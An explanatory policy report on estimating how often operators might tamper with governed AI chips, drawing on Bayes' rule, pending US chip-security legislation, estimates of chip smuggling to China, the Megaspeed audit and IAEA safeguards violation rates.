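# Estimating the prior probability of tampering with governed AI chips without historical data

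## Governed AI chips and the missing tampering rate

An AI chip is a processor for training and running large neural networks, usually a data-centre graphics processing unit (GPU). A governed chip is an AI chip with a mechanism that reports, limits or licenses its use under a law or agreement. A verifier, such as a national export-control office or a treaty inspectorate, monitors governed chips. The operator is the company or state that holds the chips, and it may have reasons to disable the mechanism, alter it or feed it false inputs. Tampering means doing any of these deliberately, so it excludes faults, in which the mechanism breaks down by itself.

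A fault and an act of tampering can produce the same signal, so a verifier can't tell from an alarm alone which occurred. The verifier also needs to know how probable tampering was before the alarm, which statisticians call the prior. They usually take the prior from a base rate, the actual frequency of an event in some population over some period. A doctor interpreting a positive test can look up how many similar patients have the disease, but no one has comparable figures for tampering with governed chips. An estimate must instead draw on operators' incentives, expert judgment, the first inspections, or related cases such as smuggling and treaty violations.

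### What the mechanisms do

Most proposals for governing AI chips involve location checks, licensing, metering or tamper-evident enclosures. A location check lets an operator prove where a chip is. In one design, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply means the chip can't be far away. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, expect such checks to let owners show cheaply that they still hold their chips and comply with export controls. Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it holds a valid cryptographic licence. A meter counts the computation a chip performs, so that an operator can back up its report of a training run's size. A tamper-evident enclosure is a case or seal that keeps a trace of any attempt to open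 it for inspectors to find, but it doesn't govern the chip by itself.

These ideas differ in readiness. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorted twenty mechanisms by how close they are to use. Regulators can already use cloud companies' billing records. On-chip metering still needs research, and Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development plus another 4 years for wide deployment. Ansari also argues that designers should aim for tamper-evident chips, on the model of nuclear inspections, rather than absolutely tamper-proof ones. If chips were truly tamper-proof, the base rate of tampering would be zero by construction. Tamper-evident chips require a prior because operators can still try to tamper with them, and the verifier has to interpret any traces.

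### The law and Nvidia's software in December 2026

No US statute yet requires exporters to put such a mechanism on AI chips. The closest bill is the Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to The Lobby News' bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act*. Under the committee's version, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, would require exporters to adopt security mechanisms. These could be on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026).

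Congress is now attaching the Act to the annual defence authorization bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add three export-control measures to the bill. The House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, the trade outlet MeriTalk reported. The Senate's version was stalled at the time. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which relayed a Politico report. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his was the last approval the measures needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them. As of 4 December, negotiators had not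 yet released the final text.

Representative Huizenga's June draft, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), gives a fair idea of what that text may contain. It would have Commerce require a mechanism on exported data-centre AI chips within one year of enactment. Periodic audits, attestations by a trusted company or location checks by timed messages would each satisfy the requirement. The draft does not direct Commerce to require kill switches, or location checks that need physical changes to hardware, and it exempts chips inside the United States. It does not name licensing or metering as options. The first governed chips under this law would therefore be exported chips with location software. Some exported chips would have no mechanism on them, because periodic audits would be enough. If the president signed the bill in December 2026 with the draft's deadlines unchanged, Commerce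 would have to impose the requirement by December 2027.

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has acted before the law required it to. It introduced a free tool called Fleet Intelligence in 2025, and on 30 November 2026 it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its GPUs, known as neoclouds, will have to use it, but gave no start date. Customers can use the tool to prove the identity and location of their chips, and the records feed BIS audits, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the tool estimates location from server data and communication delays. More than 100,000 data-centre GPUs already run under it, and Nvidia will continue to check customers' sites after shipment, according to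 *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) relays an estimate from CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best.

### From an alarm to a probability

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine a prior with an alarm. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

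posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior is the probability of tampering given the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the chip was tampered with than if it was not.

Suppose operators have tampered with 1 governed chip in 10,000. A check triggers an alarm on 92% of tampered chips (its detection probability) and on 0.5% of untampered ones (its false alarm rate). These figures are invented and describe a rather good check. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is 0.92 / 0.005 = 184. The prior odds of tampering are 1 to 9,999, so the posterior odds after an alarm are 184 to 9,999, which means that about 1.8% of alarms come from tampered chips.

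Counting chips gives the same result. Among a million chips, 100 are tampered with, and 92 of those trigger an alarm. The other 999,900 produce about 5,000 false alarms. The verifier therefore faces about 5,092 alarms, of which 92 come from tampered chips.

With the same check and a prior of 1 in 1,000, about 16% of alarms would be real. A verifier might reasonably send inspectors if an alarm had a 16% chance of being real but hesitate if the chance were 2%, so its response to the same alarm can depend on a prior for which there are no data. It takes a separate calculation to find how far an error in the prior shifts the best alarm threshold, the strength of evidence at which the verifier should raise an alarm.

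The likelihood ratio is uncertain too, but engineers can measure it by tampering with test chips and counting the alarms, then running the same check on chips known to be clean. Much of this work has not been done. Ansari notes, for example, that no published study gives false positive rates for detecting AI training from a building's power use. The prior can't be measured in a laboratory because it depends on what operators will decide to do.

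### The unit of the rate

The 1 in 10,000 above was a rate per chip on the day of the check. A verifier might instead ask what share of sites contain a tampered chip, or what share of operators tamper at all. These rates can differ by a factor of a hundred or more at the same time, so the unit must be specified before the prior can be given a number.

The tampering rate also depends on the period it covers. If 3% of operators tamper in any one year, independently of the year before, then about 14% will do so at least once in five years. If 3% of operators begin tampering each year and each alteration stays in place for two years, then about 6% have an alteration in place on any given day, and 6% is the prior to use when interpreting an alarm on that day. False alarms also accumulate. At a false alarm rate of 0.5% per check, a clean chip that is checked daily will average nearly two false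 alarms a year.

### Three factors behind the rate

Nobody can observe the rate per chip directly, but it breaks down into parts that are easier to think about:

rate per chip = probability that an operator wants to evade × probability that it chooses tampering over another route × share of its chips affected

The middle factor is easy to forget. An operator that wants forbidden computing power can buy smuggled chips or rent capacity in a data centre abroad instead of tampering. Both happen. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators in December that computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China, and one of the measures in the defence bill addresses Chinese firms' remote use of chips overseas, as Faisal reported. This evidence bears on the first factor but does not show that anyone would tamper.

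The middle factor would also probably change once governance began. Smugglers today have no need to tamper, because the chips don't report their location. Once location checks are standard, smugglers would have to get around them or stop smuggling. Some evasion that doesn't count as tampering now would then count, so rates from the ungoverned years would be too low.

As a worked example, suppose 100 operators each have 10 sites of 1,000 chips, for a total of a million chips. In a given year, 15% of operators want to evade, and 20% of those choose tampering, so 3% of operators, or three, tamper. Each tampers with 1% of its chips, or 100 chips, all at one site.

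| Unit, over one year | Tampered | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 3 | 100 | 3% |
| Site | 3 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| Chip | 300 | 1,000,000 | 0.03% |

A 3% chance of tampering per operator corresponds to a chance of 3 in 10,000 per chip. If a verifier used the 3% in Bayes' rule as the prior for a single chip, it would calculate that an alarm from the check described above was 85% likely to be real, when the correct figure is about 5%.

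Multiplying the three averages gives an accurate rate only if large and small operators behave alike. If the three tamperers were small firms with 1,000 chips each, they would alter 30 chips in total and the rate per chip would be about ten times lower, whereas it would be higher if they were the largest firms. A more accurate estimate would come from calculating the product for each class of operator and weighting it by the number of chips that class holds.

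The decomposition lets an analyst bring in evidence piece by piece, since a study of smuggling can narrow one factor and a study of some other regulated device can narrow another. It does not by itself make the factors any better known. If an analyst can place each of the first two factors only between 5% and 50%, and the share of chips only between 0.1% and 10%, the rate per chip lies anywhere from 2.5 in a million to 2.5 in a hundred, a ten-thousandfold range.

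### Tampering comes in clusters

Operators decide whether to tamper, and an operator that has worked to find a method will rarely use it on only one chip. Tampered chips will therefore be clustered by owner, and often in the same building.

In the worked example, a chip picked at random has a 0.03% chance of having been tampered with. If inspectors open one chip and confirm tampering, the chance for each of the same operator's other 9,999 chips rises to about 1%, because 99 of them are tampered with. For the other 999 chips at the same site, the chance rises to about 10%, so the verifier should inspect those first. The discovery changes the estimate less for other operators' chips, though it does prove that somebody has found a working method, which can spread to them.

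An unconfirmed alarm changes the estimate much less. One alarm on a randomly chosen chip raises the probability that its operator is tampering from 3% to about 8%. The verifier learns far more from a count of alarms. A clean site of 1,000 chips produces about 5 false alarms per check, and a site with 100 tampered chips produces about 96 alarms in all. A verifier could not confuse the two sites if false alarms were independent of each other, but faults cluster too. A bad software update or a network failure can set off alarms across a whole building. A burst of alarms at one site could therefore come from tampering or from a fault, and the verifier needs to know how often each kind of burst occurs.

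Clustering also reduces the evidence from clean chips. If 100 operators hold a million clean chips, the verifier has seen about a hundred decisions not to tamper rather than a million independent observations.

### What an empty record can mean

There is no public record of operators tampering with governed chips. There are three possible reasons for this, and only one suggests that tampering is rare.

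Perhaps no tampering occurred, and competent inspectors who examined governed chips in use found none. Such a record is evidence for a low rate, and its weight depends on how many chips the inspectors examined, how those chips were spread among operators, and how likely a check was to catch a violation.

The public record may also be empty because governed chips were in use but no one examined them, or because someone did and kept the results private. An empty record is then equally probable whether tampering is common or rare, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior equals the prior. Tampered chips may still exist, and a later inspection could find them.

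The tampering rate may be missing because no governed chips were in use. In that case, operators had no mechanism to tamper with, so searching old cases will not produce a rate.

As of December 2026, tampering data is missing mostly for this last reason, since the Chip Security Act is not yet law. The 100,000 or more GPUs under Fleet Intelligence are a partial exception. But operators have so far joined that scheme by choice, and one that planned to evade was unlikely to volunteer. Even if no tampering had occurred among these volunteers, we could infer little about the neoclouds that Nvidia now intends to force to join.

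Whether the law produces a usable record of tampering depends on details that drafters have been loosening. Calculating a rate requires a count of cases and a count of chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's March version, which required Commerce to write a rule that "includes" a duty to report failed checks and evidence of tampering. Under Huizenga's June draft, the rule "may include" that duty. Commerce may also keep a register of exported chips with their locations and users, but it does not have to. The government would have few people to look for tampering itself. The Congressional Budget Office expected the committee's version to require about ten more employees, who would also have to write regulations and process licence applications. Unless Commerce uses both of its optional powers, governed chips could be in service for years without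 anyone looking for tampering, leaving the public record empty.

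## AI chip smuggling to China as evidence of evasion

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have evaded the restrictions on a large scale. Smuggling is a natural starting point for a prior because it has left more evidence than any other evasion of a rule on AI chips. According to Grunewald's *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026), Nvidia's Jensen Huang insisted for years that there was no evidence of smuggling, until his admission to senators in December. People still disagree about how much smuggling has occurred.

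The most detailed public estimate comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, and considers it 90% likely that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU, and the newer B200 counts as about 2.5. The central estimate is roughly 3% of the world's AI computing capacity and a third of China's.

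Epoch combined two estimates of the number of chips smuggled into China. One starts from diversion, Epoch's term for chips leaving legal supply chains, and the other from chips on sale in China. Every smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, so the two totals should roughly agree.

### The alleged diversions

For the diversion estimate, Epoch collected 2024 and 2025 allegations from indictments and press investigations, excluding attempts known to have failed.

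| Alleged diversion | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Li Ming | 5,600 | 5,600 |
| "Mike", a broker | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| Seven smaller cases | about 8,000 | about 8,000 |
| Epoch's total | about 157,000 | about 282,000 |

The rows are rounded, so they don't add up exactly. Two of the twelve cases account for almost 90% of the computing capacity, so the total depends heavily on what happened in those two.

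In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of the company's servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025. The indictment identifies only $510 million worth of servers as having reached China, in April and May 2025, but it also alleges that most of the servers went there. Epoch therefore let the diverted amount vary between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion. Thailand's limited data-centre capacity is some evidence for a high figure. Grunewald points out that the Bangkok firm that reportedly received the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of capacity to run them, when all of Thailand has a few hundred.

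Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, could not at first account for 50,000 chips. Epoch let the number of these chips that went to China vary from zero to 50,000.

### Correcting for undetected cases

Some allegations are false or overstated, and some smuggling never comes to light. Epoch corrected for both:

smuggled total = alleged total × share of allegations that is accurate / share of smuggling detected

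A rough hand calculation shows the effect of each correction. Using the midpoints of the ranges for Supermicro and Megaspeed reduces 282,000 to about 191,000. Epoch's general discount for inaccurate reporting, with a median accuracy of 80%, reduces that to about 153,000. Dividing by Epoch's median detection rate of 25% gives about 610,000. Epoch's simulation drew thousands of random values for each uncertain input and produced a median of 530,000, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

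The detection rate has by far the largest effect, and nobody has measured it. Epoch based its 25% estimate partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It chose a higher rate than it would for drug smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender can trace their earlier shipments. That seems right for a company like Supermicro, which keeps sales records, but it is less convincing for smugglers who drop each shell company after a few orders. A tax authority has many more chances to notice a pattern because a taxpayer files under the same name every year.

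Epoch is also inconsistent about the upper bound of the detection rate. Its main text gives a 90% interval of 10% to 80%, while a footnote gives 10% to 60% with almost the same median. The discrepancy mainly affects the low end of the smuggling estimate. In the hand calculation, a rate of 80% implies about 190,000 smuggled H100-equivalents and a rate of 60% implies about 255,000. The high end is about 1.5 million in both cases, because both intervals start at 10%.

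A single detection rate also hides differences between large and small schemes. Suppose investigators detect 60% of the volume smuggled through schemes as large as Supermicro's but only 5% of that smuggled through small ones. The same allegations then imply about 700,000 H100-equivalents, close to the earlier answer, but small smugglers would have moved more than two-thirds of them. If a few large operators do most of the evading, a verifier should watch them closely, but if hundreds of small ones do, it needs a higher prior for small operators in general.

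Later reporting suggests that Epoch was right to assume many missing cases. Grunewald relays a report by The Information that Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang, helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China through Chinese companies. That is more than all twelve cases in Epoch's table combined. Epoch may have already counted some of these chips under Megaspeed, so adding the two figures could count them twice.

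### Counting sellers in China

Chinese law does not prohibit selling chips that the United States has restricted, so dealers in China advertise them and talk to reporters. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell the chips. Epoch multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year.

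For 2024, Epoch estimated that there were between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips, which multiply to roughly 120,000 chips a year. The average per seller is probably higher than 1,600, because a few very large dealers would raise it. For 2025, Epoch widened the range for the number of sellers to between 20 and 200, since reporters had published fewer counts. It also allowed for larger dealers between April and July 2025, when the United States blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China. The Financial Times reported that one dealer sold almost $400 million of chips in that period.

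Some buyers arrange their own smuggling without a dealer, so Epoch assumed that dealers handle about 82% of the chips and scaled the total up accordingly. This gave a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch then combined the two estimates by averaging their simulated values, giving more weight to the diversion estimate because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the resale estimate because both distributions have a long tail of very high values, and averaging draws from them pushes the median up.

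Averaging also narrows the interval. The top of the interval is about nine times the bottom for diversion and ten times for resale, but only five and a half times for the blend. The narrower interval would be justified if the errors in the two estimates were unrelated and tended to cancel out, but five cases appear in both of Epoch's lists of evidence, and the billion dollars of chips that the Financial Times found on sale may include servers from the Supermicro case. Epoch acknowledges the possible overlap. A prior should probably allow for a wider range than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

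### Why three similar estimates are not three confirmations

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, have published estimates of the same kind, and their medians look close.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total | 90% interval for the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 140,000 chips | none | none | none |
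| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

ChinaTalk's and Epoch's figures are in H100-equivalents. Epoch simulated the total separately, so its yearly medians don't add up to it.

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates the number of AI chips smuggled to China in 2024 using a simulation that extrapolates from known cases. In the simulation, smugglers either buy small batches through shell companies or set up real cloud companies abroad, order large quantities and send some of the chips on to China. The estimates range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips.

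ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* took CNAS's estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips, treated each chip as an H100, and added its own estimate for 2025. Epoch used CNAS's method of multiplying the number of sellers by sales per seller, along with CNAS's 2024 ranges for both inputs. Epoch also thanked members of the other two teams for their comments. All three groups relied on largely the same newspaper investigations. If the newspapers exaggerated, or if smugglers overstated their sales to reporters, all three estimates would be too high.

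The Supermicro case shows how much smuggling estimates depend on the same news reports. Before the case became public, ChinaTalk's model gave a median of 240,000 smuggled H100-equivalents for 2025. ChinaTalk then raised the lower bound because of the case, and the median rose 30% to 312,000. Epoch's diversion estimate depends even more on this case.

CNAS researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, although CNAS warns that the data is patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can invent stock or list the same chips as another seller.

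Customs records are a better test because they don't depend on journalists or dealers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, another Epoch analysis. At the prices in Epoch's Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, the missing $3.2 billion would buy roughly 180,000 to 210,000 H100-equivalents. That is well below Epoch's total, so it could plausibly be one country's share. However, part of such a gap can have innocent explanations. Importing countries often record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they believe the goods are going, so servers made in Malaysia and sold through a third country can appear in China's records as imports from Malaysia but not in Malaysia's as exports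 to China.

C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, less than 1% of the Malaysian trade gap. From shipment records alone, smuggling would have seemed rare.

### The Megaspeed audit

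Nvidia's audit of Megaspeed is the closest thing so far to an inspection of a large holder of AI chips. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000, according to Grunewald. Nvidia later said it had visited more of the company's warehouses and located "substantially" all of the chips, but it has not said how many it found there.

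The other evidence conflicts. Nvidia told US officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Jensen Huang testified that Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed in June 2025 because Megaspeed resisted inspections, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026). Megaspeed then imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips, according to Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg investigation. Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reported that two Chinese firms have installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, though that does not establish that the chips came from Megaspeed.

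The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation into Megaspeed, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Megaspeed denies smuggling. It says it cooperated with US inspections and has hired an American law firm to lead a full census of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

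Two careful verifiers could draw opposite conclusions from the missing 50,000 chips if they started with different priors. Suppose a company that had smuggled that many would show such a gap in 80% of first audits, while an honest company with equipment spread over several warehouses might do so in 10%. The gap would then have a likelihood ratio of 8. One verifier starts with a prior of 3%, which might suit an ordinary foreign customer, and the other starts with 30% because Megaspeed grew very quickly and has close ties to China.

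Nvidia's later statement should lower both estimates, but not by much, because Nvidia sold chips to Megaspeed and would prefer not to find that they had gone missing. If Nvidia would make such a statement in 90% of innocent cases and 45% of guilty ones, the likelihood ratio is 0.5. A count by outside auditors who matched every serial number would be much stronger evidence, perhaps with a ratio of 0.05.

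| Probability that Megaspeed smuggled the chips | Low prior | High prior |
|---|---|---|
| Before the audit | 3% | 30% |
| After the audit left 50,000 chips missing | 20% | 77% |
| After Nvidia's statement as well | 11% | 63% |
| After an outside count instead of the statement | 1% | 15% |

All of these likelihoods are invented. Using them, the first verifier would consider smuggling unlikely after Nvidia's statement, and the second would consider it more likely than not. An outside count would bring both estimates below 20%. If Megaspeed's resistance to inspections helped set the 30%, the second verifier can't also use it to update that figure, because that would count the same evidence twice.

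### What end-use checks find

Governments inspect some exports through end-use checks, in which officials visit a foreign buyer to confirm that it exists, has the goods, and is using them as declared. The Commerce Department's BIS completed 1,840 of these checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, 1,786 of them after shipment. Its annual report gives no breakdown of the results.

The State Department publishes results for Blue Lantern, its programme of checks on defence exports. Officials closed more than 350 cases in fiscal year 2025 and rated 27% of them unfavourable, according to *Defense export checks find compliance improvements*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The share was more than a third the year before, according to the firm's earlier summary, *Defense export checks find continued problems*.

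Using 27% as a prior for smuggling, let alone tampering, would be a mistake because an unfavourable rating often means something much milder than diversion. The most common cause in 2025 was a refusal to cooperate, in 55 cases. In another 29, officials had derogatory information about the buyer or considered it unreliable. In 20 cases, or about 6% of those closed, they could not confirm the order or receipt of the goods, and some of those may have involved poor paperwork. Regional rates also vary widely from year to year. In South and Central Asia the unfavourable share rose from 17% to 50%, while in sub-Saharan Africa it fell from 40% to 10%. Officials began only about 16 checks in South and Central Asia in 2025 and about 27 in sub-Saharan Africa, so a few cases can shift the rates this much.

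The larger problem is that officials choose whom to check. The State Department uses a watch list of about 295,000 names to flag export applications for possible checks. Suppose exporters send 10,000 shipments and buyers misuse 200 of them, a rate of 2%. If the watch list flags 500 shipments, including 135 of the misused ones, officials who check only flagged shipments will find a rate of 27%. The rate among the 9,500 unchecked shipments is 0.7%. Officials would also find 27% if the list had caught every misused shipment, but the overall rate would then be 1.35%. To estimate the overall rate, an analyst also needs to know what share of shipments officials flagged and how often buyers misuse unflagged ones, which requires checking some of those at random.

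Targeting raises the measured rate only if officials are good at it. In a May audit of BIS's end-use checks, the Commerce Department's inspector general (Commerce OIG, 2026) found that BIS did not always follow up when a check ended in an "unfavorable" or "unverified" rating. The audit's abstract also reports weaknesses in how BIS identifies high-risk shipments and assigns its final ratings. A June audit (Commerce OIG, 2026) noted that officers carry out post-shipment checks on less than 1% of the items exported each year to China and Hong Kong.

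Inspectors can also miss smuggled goods that are in plain sight. One order in Epoch's table, of 2,400 chips for a Chinese appliance maker, was large enough to trigger a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia. According to the report Epoch quotes, Nvidia's staff wanted to make sure the expensive equipment was properly installed. Targeting makes the 27% too high as a general rate, but inspectors also miss some violations among the buyers they visit.

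### From smuggling to tampering

The smugglers in all of these cases had no lock on the chip to defeat. They needed a willing seller, a shell company and a false label. CNAS cites dealers who disguised shipments as tea or toys. A prior for tampering therefore requires one more factor, which belongs to the middle term of the earlier decomposition:

tampering rate = smuggling rate × probability that a blocked smuggler turns to tampering

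No one has published an estimate of the second factor, so any figure for it is an assumption. We can still say what would make it large or small.

Many blocked smugglers would probably turn to something other than tampering. Chinese companies can rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, which is generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its parent company is based in China. ChinaTalk estimates that China already has access to about 1 million H100-equivalents this way, more than twice its estimate for smuggling. Buyers can also use Chinese chips or apply for the Nvidia H200s that the US government has allowed since December 2025, although Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 have entered mainland China. A smuggler who is good at forming companies and forging paperwork may know nothing about attacking hardware or firmware, and some smugglers would leave the business.

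How likely a blocked smuggler is to tamper depends heavily on the type of mechanism. If a location check runs in software and the chip keeps working without it, a smuggler can tamper by switching it off. This takes very little skill, although the verifier would see that the chip had stopped reporting. Making a chip in Shanghai appear to be in Malaysia is harder. Delaying a reply can only make a chip seem farther from the trusted server, so the smuggler would need a device near the server that has the chip's secret key and can answer in its place. If few people can extract such keys, few blocked smugglers will tamper in this way.

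Smuggling rates may also understate future tampering. Servers with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips sell in China for more than double the US price, according to The Star's *Nvidia servers hit US$3mil in China’s grey market as US closes loopholes* (2026), so anyone who could sell a working bypass would have customers. Others could easily copy a software bypass once it was written, whereas each smuggled server has to be physically transported. Congress may also restrict remote access, which would remove the most convenient alternative. And smuggling rates leave out operators who have no interest in moving chips to China but would like to hide a large training run from a meter.

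A range can be calculated from Epoch's estimate of smuggled chips, which has a median of about 3% of world computing capacity and, using the same world total, a 90% interval of about 1.3% to 7.3%. The calculation assumes that 2% of blocked smugglers would tamper if tampering requires extracting a key and renting remains legal, and that 50% would if switching off software is enough and the alternatives are no longer available, with 10% as a middle value. It also assumes that a smuggler who turns to tampering would tamper with every chip it would otherwise have smuggled.

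| Case | Smuggling rate | Share who turn to tampering | Tampering rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.3% | 2% | 0.026%, or about 1 in 3,800 |
| Middle | 3% | 10% | 0.3%, or about 1 in 330 |
| High | 7.3% | 50% | 3.65%, or about 1 in 27 |

The rates in the table are shares of computing capacity on a given day, because a smuggled chip usually stays smuggled. They only roughly indicate the share of chips, since smugglers prefer the most powerful models. The denominator also includes chips inside the United States, which the draft law would exempt. If exported chips were a third of the world's capacity and nearly all smuggled chips came from that third, every rate would triple, bringing the high case to about 11%.

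The high rate is 140 times the low one. Uncertainty about the amount of smuggling accounts for a factor of about 5.5, and the assumed share who turn to tampering accounts for a factor of 25. Even perfect smuggling data would therefore still leave a 25-fold range. Under the check described earlier, which has a likelihood ratio of 184, a single alarm would have about a 5% chance of being real in the low case, 36% in the middle case and 87% in the high case. To narrow that range, an analyst would need to know how often people break the locks on devices they own when they have a reason to.

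## Nuclear safeguards violations as a rate of treaty cheating

Under an international agreement on AI chips, some operators would be governments that had agreed to inspections, unlike smugglers, or companies acting for those governments. The longest record of how governments behave after agreeing to inspections comes from nuclear safeguards. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has been checking countries' nuclear material under comprehensive agreements since the 1970s.

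### What safeguards check

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), every member except the five recognised nuclear powers promises not to acquire nuclear weapons, declares all its nuclear material to the IAEA and accepts inspections. Inspectors check that the declaration is correct by comparing a plant's records with its contents and by installing seals and cameras. They also check that it is complete by looking for material and buildings the state left out. For this they rely partly on satellite images and on intelligence from other governments, according to *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. A state first gets a chance to explain any inconsistency. If the explanation fails, the IAEA's Director General can take the case to the agency's 35-country Board of Governors. Only the Board can find a state in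 non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council.

### Six states and seven findings

By 2022 the IAEA had reported six states to the Security Council for non-compliance, according to Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*.

| State | Year | Violation | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1991 | Secret enrichment and reprocessing | Inspections after its defeat in the Gulf War |
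| Romania | 1992 | Small reprocessing experiments in 1985 | A new government reported them |
| North Korea | 1993 | False account of its plutonium work, then refusal of an inspection | IAEA inspectors |
| Libya | 2004 | Undeclared weapons programme | The government announced it |
| Iran | 2005 | Undeclared material and facilities | An exile group |
| Syria | 2011 | Undeclared reactor | Israel bombed it in 2007 |

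Carlson dates the Iranian case to 2006, when the Board reported it, but the Board found Iran in non-compliance on 24 September 2005. It did so again on 12 June 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026). The second finding concerned Iran's failure to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) shows that on 10 June 2026 the Board referred to the 2025 finding without making a new one. But the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates the finding to June 2026, so anyone compiling a list from news reports could easily count it twice. On 9 September 2026 the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council and declared that Syria was no longer in non-compliance. That leaves six states and seven findings, with no new state since 2011.

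### From a list to a rate

At the end of June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Eight of them have narrower agreements: the five nuclear powers, plus India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty. The other 183 have comprehensive agreements, and six violators among them gives a rate of 3.3%.

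That figure covers half a century, so a yearly rate needs a count of state-years. *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials* (Roberts, 2012) reports that 181 states had agreements of some kind in 2012, or 173 without the same eight. If the number of comprehensive agreements rose in a straight line from zero in 1972 to 173 in 2012, and then to 183 by the end of 2026, states had spent about 6,000 years under them by then. Seven findings in 6,000 state-years is 0.12% a year, or about 1 in 860.

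A finding marks only the year a violation was exposed, though, and most had lasted much longer. By a rough estimate, Iraq was in violation for 10 years, North Korea for 11 before it left the treaty, Libya for 20 and Romania for one. Syria was in violation for about 25 years, counting the time its uranium stayed hidden, and Iran for about 25 in two periods. These add up to 92 state-years, or 1.5% of the total. This share is the better prior for an alarm on a given day.

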